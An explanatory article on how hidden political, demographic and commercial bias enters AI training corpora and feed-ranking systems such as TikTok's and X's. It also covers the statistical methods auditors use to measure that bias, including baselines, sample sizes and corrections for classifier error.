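# Hidden bias in AI training data and ranking systems: how it is detected and why it is hard to audit

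## What hidden bias is and where it enters

Hidden bias in AI systems is a steady tilt towards one political side, social group, language or seller, visible only across many items. Researchers also call it a slant or a lean. It can occur in a training corpus, the collection of text from which a language model learns, or in a ranking system, the software that chooses and orders what people see in search results, online shops and social media. Researchers have found it in both, often without being able to tell who put it there or whether anyone did.

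TikTok's main page is a feed of videos that a ranking system recommends to users who have not searched for anything. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 284,093 recommendations to automated accounts, most of which had first watched either Democratic or Republican material. Videos attacking the Democrats reached the Democratic-trained accounts at a rate of 14.2%, while videos attacking the Republicans reached the Republican-trained accounts at 5.8%. Attacks on either party's politicians are ordinary political speech, so a moderator could approve every one of these videos without noticing that the rates differed.

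Suppose a Democrat and a Republican watch 20 videos each, and attacks on their own side turn up at random at those two rates. The Democrat can expect about three and the Republican about one, but in roughly one such pair out of four, the Republican will see at least as many as the Democrat by chance. Over 2,000 videos each, the expected counts are 284 and 116, and the Republican will almost never see as many as the Democrat. Slant is a property of a distribution, so reading a single item, however carefully, will not reveal it. Users also have trouble spotting slant because each of them sees only one feed.

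Measuring slant also requires a baseline, the distribution that counts as "no slant". In the TikTok case, the baseline is equal treatment of the two parties' supporters. A different baseline, such as the mix of videos people upload, could give a different answer.

### From web page to answer

Most companies keep secret how they make their language models, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, does not. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents, with numbers, every stage of making one of its models.

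Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a non-profit that saves copies of public web pages, and the team started from 252.6 billion of its documents. Bias can enter during the crawl, before any model developer has made a choice, because some groups write far more on the open web than others and some sites block crawlers.

Next, quality filters determine which pages stay in the corpus. A filter can be a rule or a classifier (a program that assigns labels to texts). The Olmo team's rules removed spam and adult sites, very short or very long pages, pages full of repetition, and everything that was not in English. Together they removed 84.6% of the documents. The team then deleted copies and near-copies, which cut the remainder by 75%, to 9.7 billion. Even this step shifts the balance of the corpus, because a news agency report that hundreds of sites reprint now counts about once, whereas a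 reader browsing the web would have seen it many times.

The remaining pages went through a second kind of filter, a classifier that scored each page for quality. The team trained it using chatbot conversations, sets of instructions with answers, and plain-language explanations from a Reddit forum as examples of "good" text, and a sample of ordinary web pages as examples of "bad" text. The score therefore measures how closely a page resembles the "good" examples, so a sermon or a party newsletter may score low even if it is well written. In one example from the team, the lowest-scoring 40% of pages are removed and the top 5% appear seven times.

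Bias can also enter through the data mixture, the share of each topic and source. Ettinger and colleagues sorted web pages into 24 topics, including "Politics". They trained many very small models on different mixtures, tested each one, and fitted a statistical model to predict which mixture would score best. The winning mixture contained much more science, mathematics, technology and software. When the team changed the tests to emphasize question answering, mathematics or coding, the best mixture changed too. So the amount of political text in the corpus depends on tests of other skills, and it can change without anyone holding a view on politics.

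In pretraining, the long first stage, the model adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to predict the next fragment of text, trillions of times. A shorter stage follows on selected material, some of which other companies' models had generated, so the new model can pick up the older models' habits. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. Olmo 3 was trained first to imitate sample answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with rewards for good ones. Whoever writes the samples or decides which answer in a pair is better can bias the model, intentionally or not.

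### From a pool of posts to a screen

A ranking system works on items that already exist. X, formerly Twitter, is the most convenient example because it has published much of its code. In the notes to a May 2026 release, X (2026) describes how it assembles the "For You" feed each time a user opens it.

The first step is candidate selection. The system gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows and adds posts from the rest of the site that resemble what the user has liked before. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, put the pool at about 1,700 posts in the 2025 version of the code. A post outside the pool has no chance of being shown, however well it might have scored. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts and posts by blocked authors, and a later filter removes spam and violence. Any of these filters can introduce bias if it removes one side's posts more often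 than the other's.

Scoring comes next, and it depends on engagement: what users do with an item, such as watching, liking, sharing or commenting. For each post, a model predicts the probability of 15 actions, from a like to a report of abuse. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

The probabilities are forecasts. The weights are a judgement about what each reaction is worth, and the company makes that judgement. In X's 2023 code, according to Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, a like counted 0.5, a repost 1.0 and a reply 13.5; weights that X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. Take two invented posts, and leave the weights for likes and reposts as they were:

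| | Like | Repost | Reply | Score with reply at 13.5 | Score with reply at 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 20% | 5% | 1% | 0.285 | 0.200 |
| Post B | 4% | 1% | 2% | 0.300 | 0.130 |

Changing the weight moves post A from behind post B to first place by a wide margin, even though the posts and readers' opinions of them haven't changed. If one political camp tends to write posts like A and the other posts like B, changing that one number shifts the whole feed towards the first camp.

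The system then adjusts the scores, for example by lowering those of posts whose authors appear repeatedly, before it sorts the posts and shows the top ones. In the 2025 code, Bekavac and Mayer found default settings that multiply a reply's score by 0.75, and by 0.75 again if the viewer does not follow the reply's author. Together, the two reductions leave 56% of the original score.

Finally, ranking creates a feedback loop. The model bases its next predictions partly on what a user has liked, answered or shared. Posts near the top get more reactions partly because more people see them, so an early advantage can grow, whatever its origin.

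The two pipelines have also begun to merge. The ranking model in X's latest release derives from Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI. In the 2025 code, Grok could label posts as "spam" or "low quality", for example, and filters could act on those labels. Bekavac and Mayer found no definition of the labels in the release. If Grok picked up a bias from its training text, that bias could affect the feed.

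### Political, demographic and commercial slant

Political slant favours a party, an ideology or a position on some policy. The same kind of technology can slant either way. The TikTok team found a skew towards Republicans, but according to *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, their 2023 study of YouTube found a skew to the left.

Demographic or linguistic slant favours some groups of people or speakers of some languages, and it is often easy to see. For example, the developers of a large model described in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) keep only web pages that a classifier confidently identifies as English or Chinese, which excludes pages in Swahili or Portuguese from that part of the corpus. Other cases are harder to find. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) identifies one in which a language model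 that favours certain subjects or styles also favours the groups who tend to write that way. This can happen even when the model has no information about who wrote each text.

Commercial slant favours a seller, a product or the platform itself, and it is older than the web. Guillaud (2026), in *Auditer l'IA*, a review of the book *Auditing AI*, describes how American Airlines built Sabre, an early computer system for booking flights that other airlines also used, and gave its own seats prominence. Rivals noticed that many of their flights did not come up as available and demanded an audit, and US regulators eventually insisted on a system with public rules. Modern platforms can slant rankings in more ways. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Recommendation Power*, compare a platform's recommendations with independent advice and list fifteen other objectives that can make its rankings depart from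 that advice, including promoting its own offers, selling placement and keeping users in the app. They note that users often cannot tell whether an item ranks high because it is relevant or because somebody paid.

These categories overlap. If the people who pay for extra reach on a social network happen to lean one way politically, a boost sold for commercial reasons also favors their political side.

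### Lean and intent

A slant doesn't prove intent, but some slants are deliberate. X's 2023 code deliberately multiplied the scores of users with the blue checkmark, which anyone could buy, by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Developers also filter training text on purpose. For example, the JoyAI pipeline includes a classifier that removes "policy-prohibited data".

Bias can also arise without any such instruction. One side may produce more videos, or more popular ones. A spam filter may wrongly flag posts written in a particular dialect. Ranking by predicted engagement can also favour one side. *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election* (Biswas, Sabet and Lin, 2025) studied 51,680 political videos and found that toxic and partisan ones consistently drew more engagement. A feed that ranks by predicted engagement will tend to promote such videos, and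 if one party's supporters make more of them, that party gains reach.

Li and Gao found a mechanism of this kind in X's scoring rule. Because the score is a sum, many quick likes can make up for a lack of replies. Among posts with equal total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of engagement for posts linking to low-credibility sites and 46.4% for posts linking to high-credibility ones. A sum therefore gives the less credible posts more exposure than a rule that requires some replies first. When they rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm and ran it on election posts, changing the weights did little to narrow the exposure gap and sometimes widened it, while requiring a minimum of predicted replies and quotes narrowed it considerably. This simulation shows that the scoring rule is enough to create such a lean, but not how much of the lean on the live site comes from the rule.

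Intent can also become hard to see when a learned model replaces written rules. The checkmark multipliers no longer run in the 2025 code, but the ranking model still receives each author's checkmark status as an input. Bekavac and Mayer could not determine how much this affects ranking, or even whether it helps. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann argues that X's owner, Elon Musk, no longer needs programmers to write his preferences into the code, because a model trained on engagement has already learned that anger holds attention. This is his interpretation of the code release, and he offers no measurements to support it. Still, his argument points to a case between accidental and intended bias, because a company that discovers an accidental bias and decides to leave it in place has arguably begun to intend it.

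Most detection methods cannot show whether a bias is deliberate, because they compare a system's output with a baseline, and a deliberate tilt and an accidental one can produce the same numbers. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, say their TikTok data cannot show whether the tilt they found comes from the platform's rules, the supply of videos or some other cause.

### Kinds of audit

An audit is a structured test of a system by someone who wants to know how it treats different inputs or people. Researchers run five main kinds:

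- They sample a corpus and count what is in it, for example how many documents support each side of a dispute.
- They send queries to a search engine or a language model and compare the answers.
- They run simulated accounts, also known as sock puppets, which imitate users so that the researchers can record what a feed shows them.
- They experiment with real users, changing the feed for some and leaving it alone for others.
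- They inspect the system from inside, reading its code, data or internal records.

Queries and simulated accounts need only black-box access, where the auditor can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the data, code or model weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks this as the weakest form of access to a trained model, but also as the minimum for an informative audit, since the evidence at least comes from the actual system. The main weakness of black-box access is that auditors cannot test every subject. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that some of a model's preferences are difficult or even impossible to detect until someone tests the specific subject they concern.

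Inspecting these systems from the inside would help, but it hardly ever happens. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits. Only one audit examined source code directly, and that code came from news apps.

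## How a small lean is measured

Most audits produce a count, such as 550 search results in favour of a policy and 450 against it. Whether that count shows a slant depends on what the auditor compares it with.

### One set of results, six baselines

Suppose those 1,000 results answer questions about rent control in a country that recently held a referendum on it. The numbers below are invented.

| Baseline | What the auditor compares with | Verdict on 55% in favour |
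|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% for each side | Slant in favour, 5 points |
| Vote shares | 60% of voters backed rent control | Slant against, 5 points |
| Supply | 48% of all pages on the subject are in favour | Slant in favour, 7 points |
| Relevance | 55% of the pages that best answer the questions are in favour | No slant |
| Users' preferences | 70% of the pages these users choose to read are in favour | Slant against, 15 points |
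| Readers' judgement | Readers call 20% of the results slanted in favour and 30% slanted against | Slant against |

The last verdict can differ from the plain count because a page supporting rent control may have a tone that readers find fair, while pages opposing it may sound angry.

Each baseline has a weakness. Equal shares suit a dispute between two sides of similar standing, but they would also require as many pages denying that smoking causes cancer as affirming it. Vote shares differ between countries, so the same chatbot answer could count as centrist in one and left-wing in another. Supply is a good baseline for testing the ranking step alone, because it shows whether the system changes the mix it receives. But it misses bias in the supply itself, including any that earlier rankings created by rewarding one side's authors. Users' preferences have the same problem, since past recommendations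 helped form them. Someone also has to decide which pages are relevant.

An auditor has to choose the baseline before seeing the count, because choosing it afterward can produce almost any verdict. The auditor must also decide how to count. In search results, for instance, the top item usually deserves more weight than the tenth.

### Whether any baseline is neutral

Grimmelmann (2011), in *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality*, examined the idea that the law should make search engines treat websites even-handedly. He found eight meanings of "neutral" and thought none workable. Treating all websites alike would defeat the purpose of a search engine, which people use because it tells websites apart. Maximising users' satisfaction is too vague for a regulator to enforce, and returning only "good" results means dictating what people may see. Grimmelmann argues that search always involves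 guessing what a stranger wants, whereas regulators need an objective standard. But he is arguing against a general duty of neutrality. A narrower test, such as whether equally relevant pages from two parties rank equally high, avoids the objection about treating all websites alike, but it still needs a definition of "equally relevant".

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that a moderate answer is also a political position, and that the idea of neutrality itself favours certain values, such as tolerance. In their view, saying nothing helps whichever side is already stronger. They also argue that no one can fully verify neutrality, because the effects of an answer are uncertain and the developer's intentions are hidden. They propose approximating neutrality and describe eight ways to do so. Some of these conflict. One gives every user much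 the same answer whatever the system knows about them, while another gives each user a model that shares their leanings, so a system that does well on one will do badly on the other.

They also hold, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, that neutrality can be a matter of degree. An auditor can therefore show that one model is to the left of another, or that a feed treats two parties' supporters differently, without locating a point of perfect neutrality. But the auditor has to defend the baseline before calling the difference unfair.

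### Letting readers decide

One way to handle the dispute is to ask ordinary readers what they find slanted. In a study from the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 contested political questions to 24 language models from eight companies. They showed the answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who compared them in pairs and made 180,126 judgements, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Respondents said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were, and then gave the direction of any bias, as Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. The researchers averaged these judgements into a score for each model.

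Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that readers perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17, where negative scores mean a lean towards the Democrats. Readers saw that lean on 27 topics and no slant on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02. Readers saw its answers as leaning towards the Democrats on six topics, towards the Republicans on three and neither way on 21.

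Democrats also perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of seven of the eight companies, although they saw less of it than Republicans did. Their answers are more persuasive than Republican complaints, which alone would prove little because people with strong views often think neutral coverage is hostile to them.

The method measures how slanted an answer seems to readers, and Hall conceded to Harrison that a factually correct answer may not seem neutral. Most of the study's questions were about values, such as whether to keep the death penalty, which reduces this problem but leaves open how readers would score factual answers. Readers may also respond to tone. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the answers used more words like "complex" and "balance", and readers found them less slanted. So a company could probably improve its score by training its model to hedge.

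Surveys on this scale are expensive, and AI graders are a cheaper alternative. OpenAI and Anthropic both used them in their studies of political bias. But Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that language models' ratings of slant often differ from those of human readers.

The Washington Post later reused the questions with a different test of balance. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, limited each answer to 30 words and checked whether it gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tried to repeat the test and got a similar figure with the newspaper's instructions. The figure fell to 62.0% without the word limit and to 34.0% without any of the instructions. Dropping questions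 that did not really divide the two parties, such as whether the US should conquer territory for resources, brought it down to 15.8%.

Two AI models then graded the answers again, this time for any preference between the arguments. By this measure, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers leaned left at least slightly. Both results can be right, because an answer can present both sides and still favour one. But the second result depends on AI graders, and the author checked only samples of their work by hand.

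The measured lean also depends on the kind of question asked. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) criticises the methods of many bias studies, especially those that give models questionnaires, but concludes that a left-wing lean must exist because so many papers report one. That agreement is weaker evidence if the studies share a flaw. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared models' answers to a Swiss political questionnaire with their votes on 48 real referendums, and found that models which looked left-wing on the questionnaire clustered around the centre on the referendums. Two models voted No on 83–94% of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative, which looks more like caution about change than a left-wing or right-wing position. The paper also reports that a model's place on the questionnaire did not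 predict its votes, but this finding is weak because only nine models took the referendum test, far too few to estimate a correlation precisely.

### How many items an audit needs

Even a balanced system will produce uneven counts by chance, as a fair coin does. If each of n items is equally likely to favour either side, the share favouring one side typically differs from 50% by about 0.5/√n, which is called the standard error. For 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so a 52/48 split could easily arise by chance.

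Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a slant that does not exist (the "5% level") and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does ("80% power"). To meet both conditions, the true lean has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 for the 5% level plus 0.84 for the power. For a lean of two points:

2.8 × 0.5/√n = 0.02, so √n = 70 and n = 4,900

An auditor needs about 4,900 items to tell a 52/48 split from an even one. Detecting a 60/40 split takes only about 200 items, but a 51/49 split takes nearly 20,000, because halving the lean quadruples the number needed. Only items that take a side count towards these totals. If 6% of the documents in a corpus take a side, the auditor has to sample about 82,000 documents to find 4,900 that do.

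The calculation also assumes that the items are independent, and items from one account rarely are. If a simulated account happens to watch a gun-rights video early on, its next 50 recommendations may resemble one another. The within-account correlation measures this resemblance: 0 means that two items from the same account are no more alike than items from different accounts, and 1 means that they always lean the same way. The number of items needed grows by a factor called the design effect:

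design effect = 1 + (items per account − 1) × correlation

With 50 items per account and a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The audit now needs about 16,900 items, or 338 accounts.

Recording more items from each account soon adds little information. At this correlation, 50 items from one account carry as much information as 14.5 independent ones, and 500 items carry as much as 19. The limit is 20 independent items per account, so an audit with fewer than 245 accounts cannot reach the equivalent of 4,900 independent items, however many it records from each. Ten items from each of about 710 accounts, or 7,100 items, would reach that total.

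Websites and questions form clusters, as accounts do, because documents from the same website resemble one another, and so do answers to the same question. In the Hoover study, each person made about 18 judgements, and the judgements covered 30 topics in total. Recruiting more people would show more precisely how Americans see the answers to those questions, but it would reveal nothing about other questions.

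### When the classifier makes mistakes

Auditors can't read hundreds of thousands of documents, so they use a classifier to label each one as left, right or neutral. The classifier's mistakes can make a balanced corpus look slanted. For example, suppose a corpus is 3% left, 3% right and 94% neutral. The classifier recognises 60% of the left texts and 75% of the right ones, and labels the rest neutral. It also mislabels 2% of neutral texts as left and 0.5% as right. It would therefore label about 3.7% of the corpus as left and 2.7% as right.

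| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 3.00% | 3.00% |
| Correctly labelled | 60% × 3% = 1.80% | 75% × 3% = 2.25% |
| Neutral texts mislabelled | 2% × 94% = 1.88% | 0.5% × 94% = 0.47% |
| Reported share | 3.68% | 2.72% |

The audit reports 1.35 left texts for every right one, although the true ratio is 1. The classifier is worse at recognising left texts than right ones, so the whole surplus comes from neutral texts mislabelled "left". Neutral texts are so common that a 2% error rate is enough for them to make up more than half of everything labelled "left". *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) derives the same result for posts that break a platform's rules: the rarer the category, the more false positives distort its measured share. A larger sample narrows the margin of error around the wrong ratio but does not correct it.

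Real classifiers make lopsided errors. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025), the classifier used on training corpora correctly identified 59% of left-leaning news articles and 75% of right-leaning ones. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models often label neutral articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of "Far Left" content but only 2.0% of "Far Right" content.

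If the auditor knows the error rates, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 removes the distortion:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The numerator subtracts the false positives, and the denominator corrects for the texts that the classifier misses. In the example, 1.88% of all texts are wrongly labelled "left" and 97% are not left, so the false-positive rate for "left" is 1.88 / 97, or 1.94%. The corrected share is (3.68% − 1.94%) / (60% − 1.94%) = 3.0%. The same calculation for "right" gives 3.0%, so the slant disappears. To correct all three labels at once, the auditor puts the error rates into a table called a confusion matrix and solves for the true shares.

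The error rates usually come from a sample that people have labelled by hand. That sample must contain the same kind of text as the corpus, because a classifier that does well on news articles may do badly on forum posts or sermons. It must also be large. If the auditor knows the false-positive rate for "left" only to within half a percentage point, the corrected share could be anywhere from about 2.2% to 3.8%, which is too wide a range to show whether the corpus leans. Even that precision takes about 3,000 hand-labelled neutral texts.

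Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested the correction on language models that grade other models' answers. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. In a simulation with 1,000 test items and 200 hand-labelled ones, the usual interval almost never contained it without the correction, while the corrected interval contained it about as often as it should. But the correction makes estimates less precise. When they applied the method to real votes on which of two chatbots had answered better, the corrected intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, far too wide to detect a two-point lean.

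Another method, prediction-powered inference, takes the classifier's share and adds the average gap between human and classifier labels in the hand-labelled sample. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) uses it to correct labels on 17.7 million posts. It works well if the sample is drawn at random from the material under study. Lee and colleagues show that it gives wrong estimates when the sample has a different mix of categories from that material, for example because the auditor picked extra political texts to label. The Rogan–Gladen formula still works in that case, as long as the classifier makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in the sample as in the full material.

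A simpler approach is to replace the classifier's labels with human ones wherever those exist. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) warns that this can leave the result biased, since the other labels keep their errors. All of these methods also treat the human labels as correct, so if the labellers share a political lean, the corrected figure will contain it too.

### Testing many topics at once

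Audits often test topics such as abortion, immigration and taxes separately. Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a slant that is not there. With 15 independent topics and no slant on any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. An auditor who reports only the topic with the most striking result will therefore often be reporting noise.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 15 topics has to pass at the 0.33% level, which raises the number of items needed per topic to detect a 52/48 split from 4,900 to about 8,900. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real slants. The auditor ranks the results from smallest to largest p-value, the probability of a lean at least that large arising by chance. The smallest p-value has to be below 5% divided by 15, the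 next below 5% divided by 14, and so on until one fails. Ceron and colleagues applied this method across all their combinations of datasets, models and policies.

The problem also applies to the Hoover results. If a model had no slant on any of the 30 topics, separate tests at the 5% level would still flag one or two of them on average. Such false positives cannot explain the 27 topics on which readers saw o3 lean left, but they could explain one or two of Gemini's nine.

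### Showing that a system has no slant

An audit that finds no significant slant does not show that the system is balanced, because the audit may have been too small to detect one. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which deals with whether shrinking a model changes its performance, states that failing to find a difference "is not evidence of equivalence".

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The auditor sets a margin, the smallest slant that would matter in practice, and then tries to show that the true slant is smaller. The standard procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), uses one test for each direction to rule out a slant beyond the margin. At the 5% level, this means checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

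Suppose the margin for a negligible slant is two points either side of 50%, and 50.3% of items favour one party. With 2,000 items, the confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 52.1%. The audit has found no slant, but it can't rule out one of more than two points because the interval extends past 52%. With 10,000 items, the interval runs from 49.5% to 51.1%, and the auditor can say that any slant is smaller than two points. A very large audit can detect a slant that is real but negligible. With a million items, a share of 50.2% differs from 50% by much more than chance would be likely to produce, but it is well inside the margin.

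The result then depends on the margin, since a wide one will pass almost any system. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of three points on a 100-point quality scale because human raters usually disagree by more than that, and it also reports results for margins of five and seven points. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) combines equivalence tests with a correction for multiple testing in a study of 15 topics in C4, a widely used training corpus. It found that economic topics were relatively balanced and social ones leaned left.

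*Relative Bias* (2025) sets its margin by measuring how far other language models' average bias scores differ from one another. It counts a model as deviating only if it falls outside that range. This is a reasonable way to find a model that differs from the rest, but if most models lean the same way, as readers in the Hoover study thought, it will miss that shared lean and may flag a balanced model as deviating.

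## How crawling and filtering decide who is in the training data

A web page gets into a training corpus only if a crawler finds it and every later filter keeps it. Researchers can test any of these filters by running it on similar texts from two groups of writers and comparing the share of each set it keeps. The baseline is that the filter keeps the same share of both.

It is hard to decide which texts are similar enough to compare. If one group writes mostly about fashion and the other about law, a filter may treat their writing differently because of the subject and not the authors. Researchers testing whether a filter penalises a dialect should therefore compare texts on the same subject. They should not control for subject when measuring whose writing ends up in the corpus, because authors excluded for their subject are still missing.

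### Which pages arrive, and which count as English

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) looked up the server locations of 175,000 pages in C4, a corpus built from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. The United States hosted 51.3% of the pages. For every 10,000 American pages there were 340 from India, ten from the Philippines, six from Pakistan and three from Nigeria, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers. A server's location is a poor guide to an author's, since a Nigerian newspaper may rent a server in Virginia, but gaps this large are unlikely to come from rented servers alone. The pages were also counted after C4's filters had been applied, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the crawl.

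Developers of English corpora then remove every page that a classifier does not recognise as English. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found that this step alone left 28.2% of the text in a sample of Common Crawl. Most of the removed text is in other languages, but not all of it.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used website owners' descriptions of themselves to find out whose English pages get filtered out. They collected 10.3 million sites with an "about" page and used software to extract each owner's interests, occupation and country. They then ran ten filters, four of which detect English, on another page from each site. One of the four, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. The language filters sometimes mistook the names of local people, places and products for another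 language. Other pages scored low because they mixed English with a second language or included a translation, and the filters score each page as a whole. All four gave Asian sites the lowest scores even after the researchers controlled for topic and length. The true gap may be larger, because every page in the study had already passed a loose test for English.

### Blocklists and rules

Some blocklists contain websites, and others contain words. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes a corpus whose makers identified adult pages with a website blocklist of about 3.7 million entries, which schools normally use to control internet access. C4's makers dropped any page containing even one word from a list of "bad" words, whatever the context. That list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

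Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 without the word list to see what it had removed. The list had cut about 8% of all pages, but 42% of those that a dialect classifier labelled as African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar. It had also removed 32% of pages in the English associated with Hispanic Americans, compared with 6.2% of pages in the English associated with white Americans. Only 31% of the removed pages they sampled belonged to mainly sexual topics. Others dealt with medicine, law or politics.

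The 42% figure should be treated with some caution because the dialect classifier was trained on tweets. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language to check C4 pages that the same classifier had labelled as containing the dialect. The speakers found features of it in fewer than half of the pages, and in only 23% of those the classifier was most confident about. Many of the pages without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The word list certainly removed pages with this label more often, but the 42% partly reflects how often it removed pages about hip-hop.

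Word lists affect men and women differently too. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, searched Common Crawl pages for the names of known people. C4's word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions were removed by word lists and toxicity filters, so part of this gap comes from the filters working as intended.

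For a later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. This probably overstates the filters' error rate, because the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which automated systems disagreed.

Even rules that judge only a page's form remove some kinds of site more than others. A widely copied set, from DeepMind's model Gopher, removes pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols, or that lack common words such as "the" and "of". When Lucy and colleagues applied these rules, they removed 47% of the pages from one group of fashion sites and 19% of those from legal sites. Shops often put their information in photographs, which leaves little running text. The rules also removed a slightly larger share of pages by organisations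 (28.3%) than by individuals (25.9%), though the researchers had expected the opposite.

### How a learned quality filter works

A learned quality filter, like the one in the Olmo 3 pipeline, scores pages by how closely they resemble text that the developer considers good. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. They trained it on 240 million words of text treated as good, drawn equally from Wikipedia, books and web pages recommended by Reddit users, and 240 million words of ordinary text from random Common Crawl pages.

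The classifier counts words and short phrases, multiplies each count by a weight, and turns the total into a probability:

P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ weight × count))

Here b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights until text chosen as good examples scores high and ordinary text scores low. The classifier then scores every page in the crawl. The developer keeps the pages above a threshold or, as OpenAI did, picks pages at random, favoring those with higher scores.

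The classifier learns which words are more common in its high-quality examples than on the web at large, and those words depend on who wrote the examples. Gururangan and colleagues cite figures from 2016 in which 71% of Reddit users were men, 59% were between 18 and 29, and 43% were liberal against 19% conservative. In an open copy of the Reddit-recommended collection, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, with the BBC and the Guardian at the top. A page that uses the vocabulary of these sources will score well, and people whose education and interests resemble those of the sources' writers are more likely to write such a page.

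To test this, the researchers scored 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. The articles are all student journalism, so the kind of publication is roughly constant, and each school's location shows what sort of community it serves. For the 968 schools with enough data, the researchers then used regression to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. The table applies their estimates to two invented schools.

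| | School A | School B | B's advantage in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural share of the county | 100% | 0% | 6.9 points |
| Adults with a degree | 15% | 65% | 3.0 points |
| Median home value | $100,000 | $400,000 | 2.0 points |
| Number of students | 400 | 1,600 | 1.2 points |

Each effect is modest, but together they put school B about 13 points ahead on a 100-point scale. These factors, with a few others such as whether a school is public, explain only 14% of the variation between schools, so the filter does not simply detect wealth. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the election scored about 35 points higher than those about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about five points.

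Schools in Democratic-leaning counties also scored higher in a simple comparison, which could tilt a corpus politically. But such counties also tend to be more urban and educated, and researchers have found a similar political tilt in corpora with quite different filters.

The scores had little to do with accuracy. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same, which helps explain how deliberately planted text can get through the filter. On English-language exam essays, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's grade did.

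### From average scores to survival

Gururangan and colleagues compared average scores, not survival rates (the share of each group's pages that the filter keeps). How much a gap in scores affects survival rates depends on where the developer sets the threshold. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and group B's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower. A threshold that keeps 90% of group A's pages keeps 84% of group B's, while one that keeps 10% of group A's keeps only 5.7% of group B's. With the same classifier and the same pages, the stricter threshold raises the ratio of group A's survival rate to group B's from 1.08 to 1.76.

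Lucy and colleagues kept only the top 10% of pages under each filter. If topic made no difference, 10% of the pages on every topic would survive. A classifier trained on Reddit-recommended pages kept 32% of news and media pages and 43% of pages by game developers, whereas one trained on Wikipedia favoured composers, conductors and sopranos. When the researchers removed the bottom 10% instead, the Reddit-trained classifier removed 31% of home inspectors' pages. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations generally scored slightly lower, but the wealth of the author's country made no significant difference. For the quality classifiers, topic usually mattered more than where the author was from.

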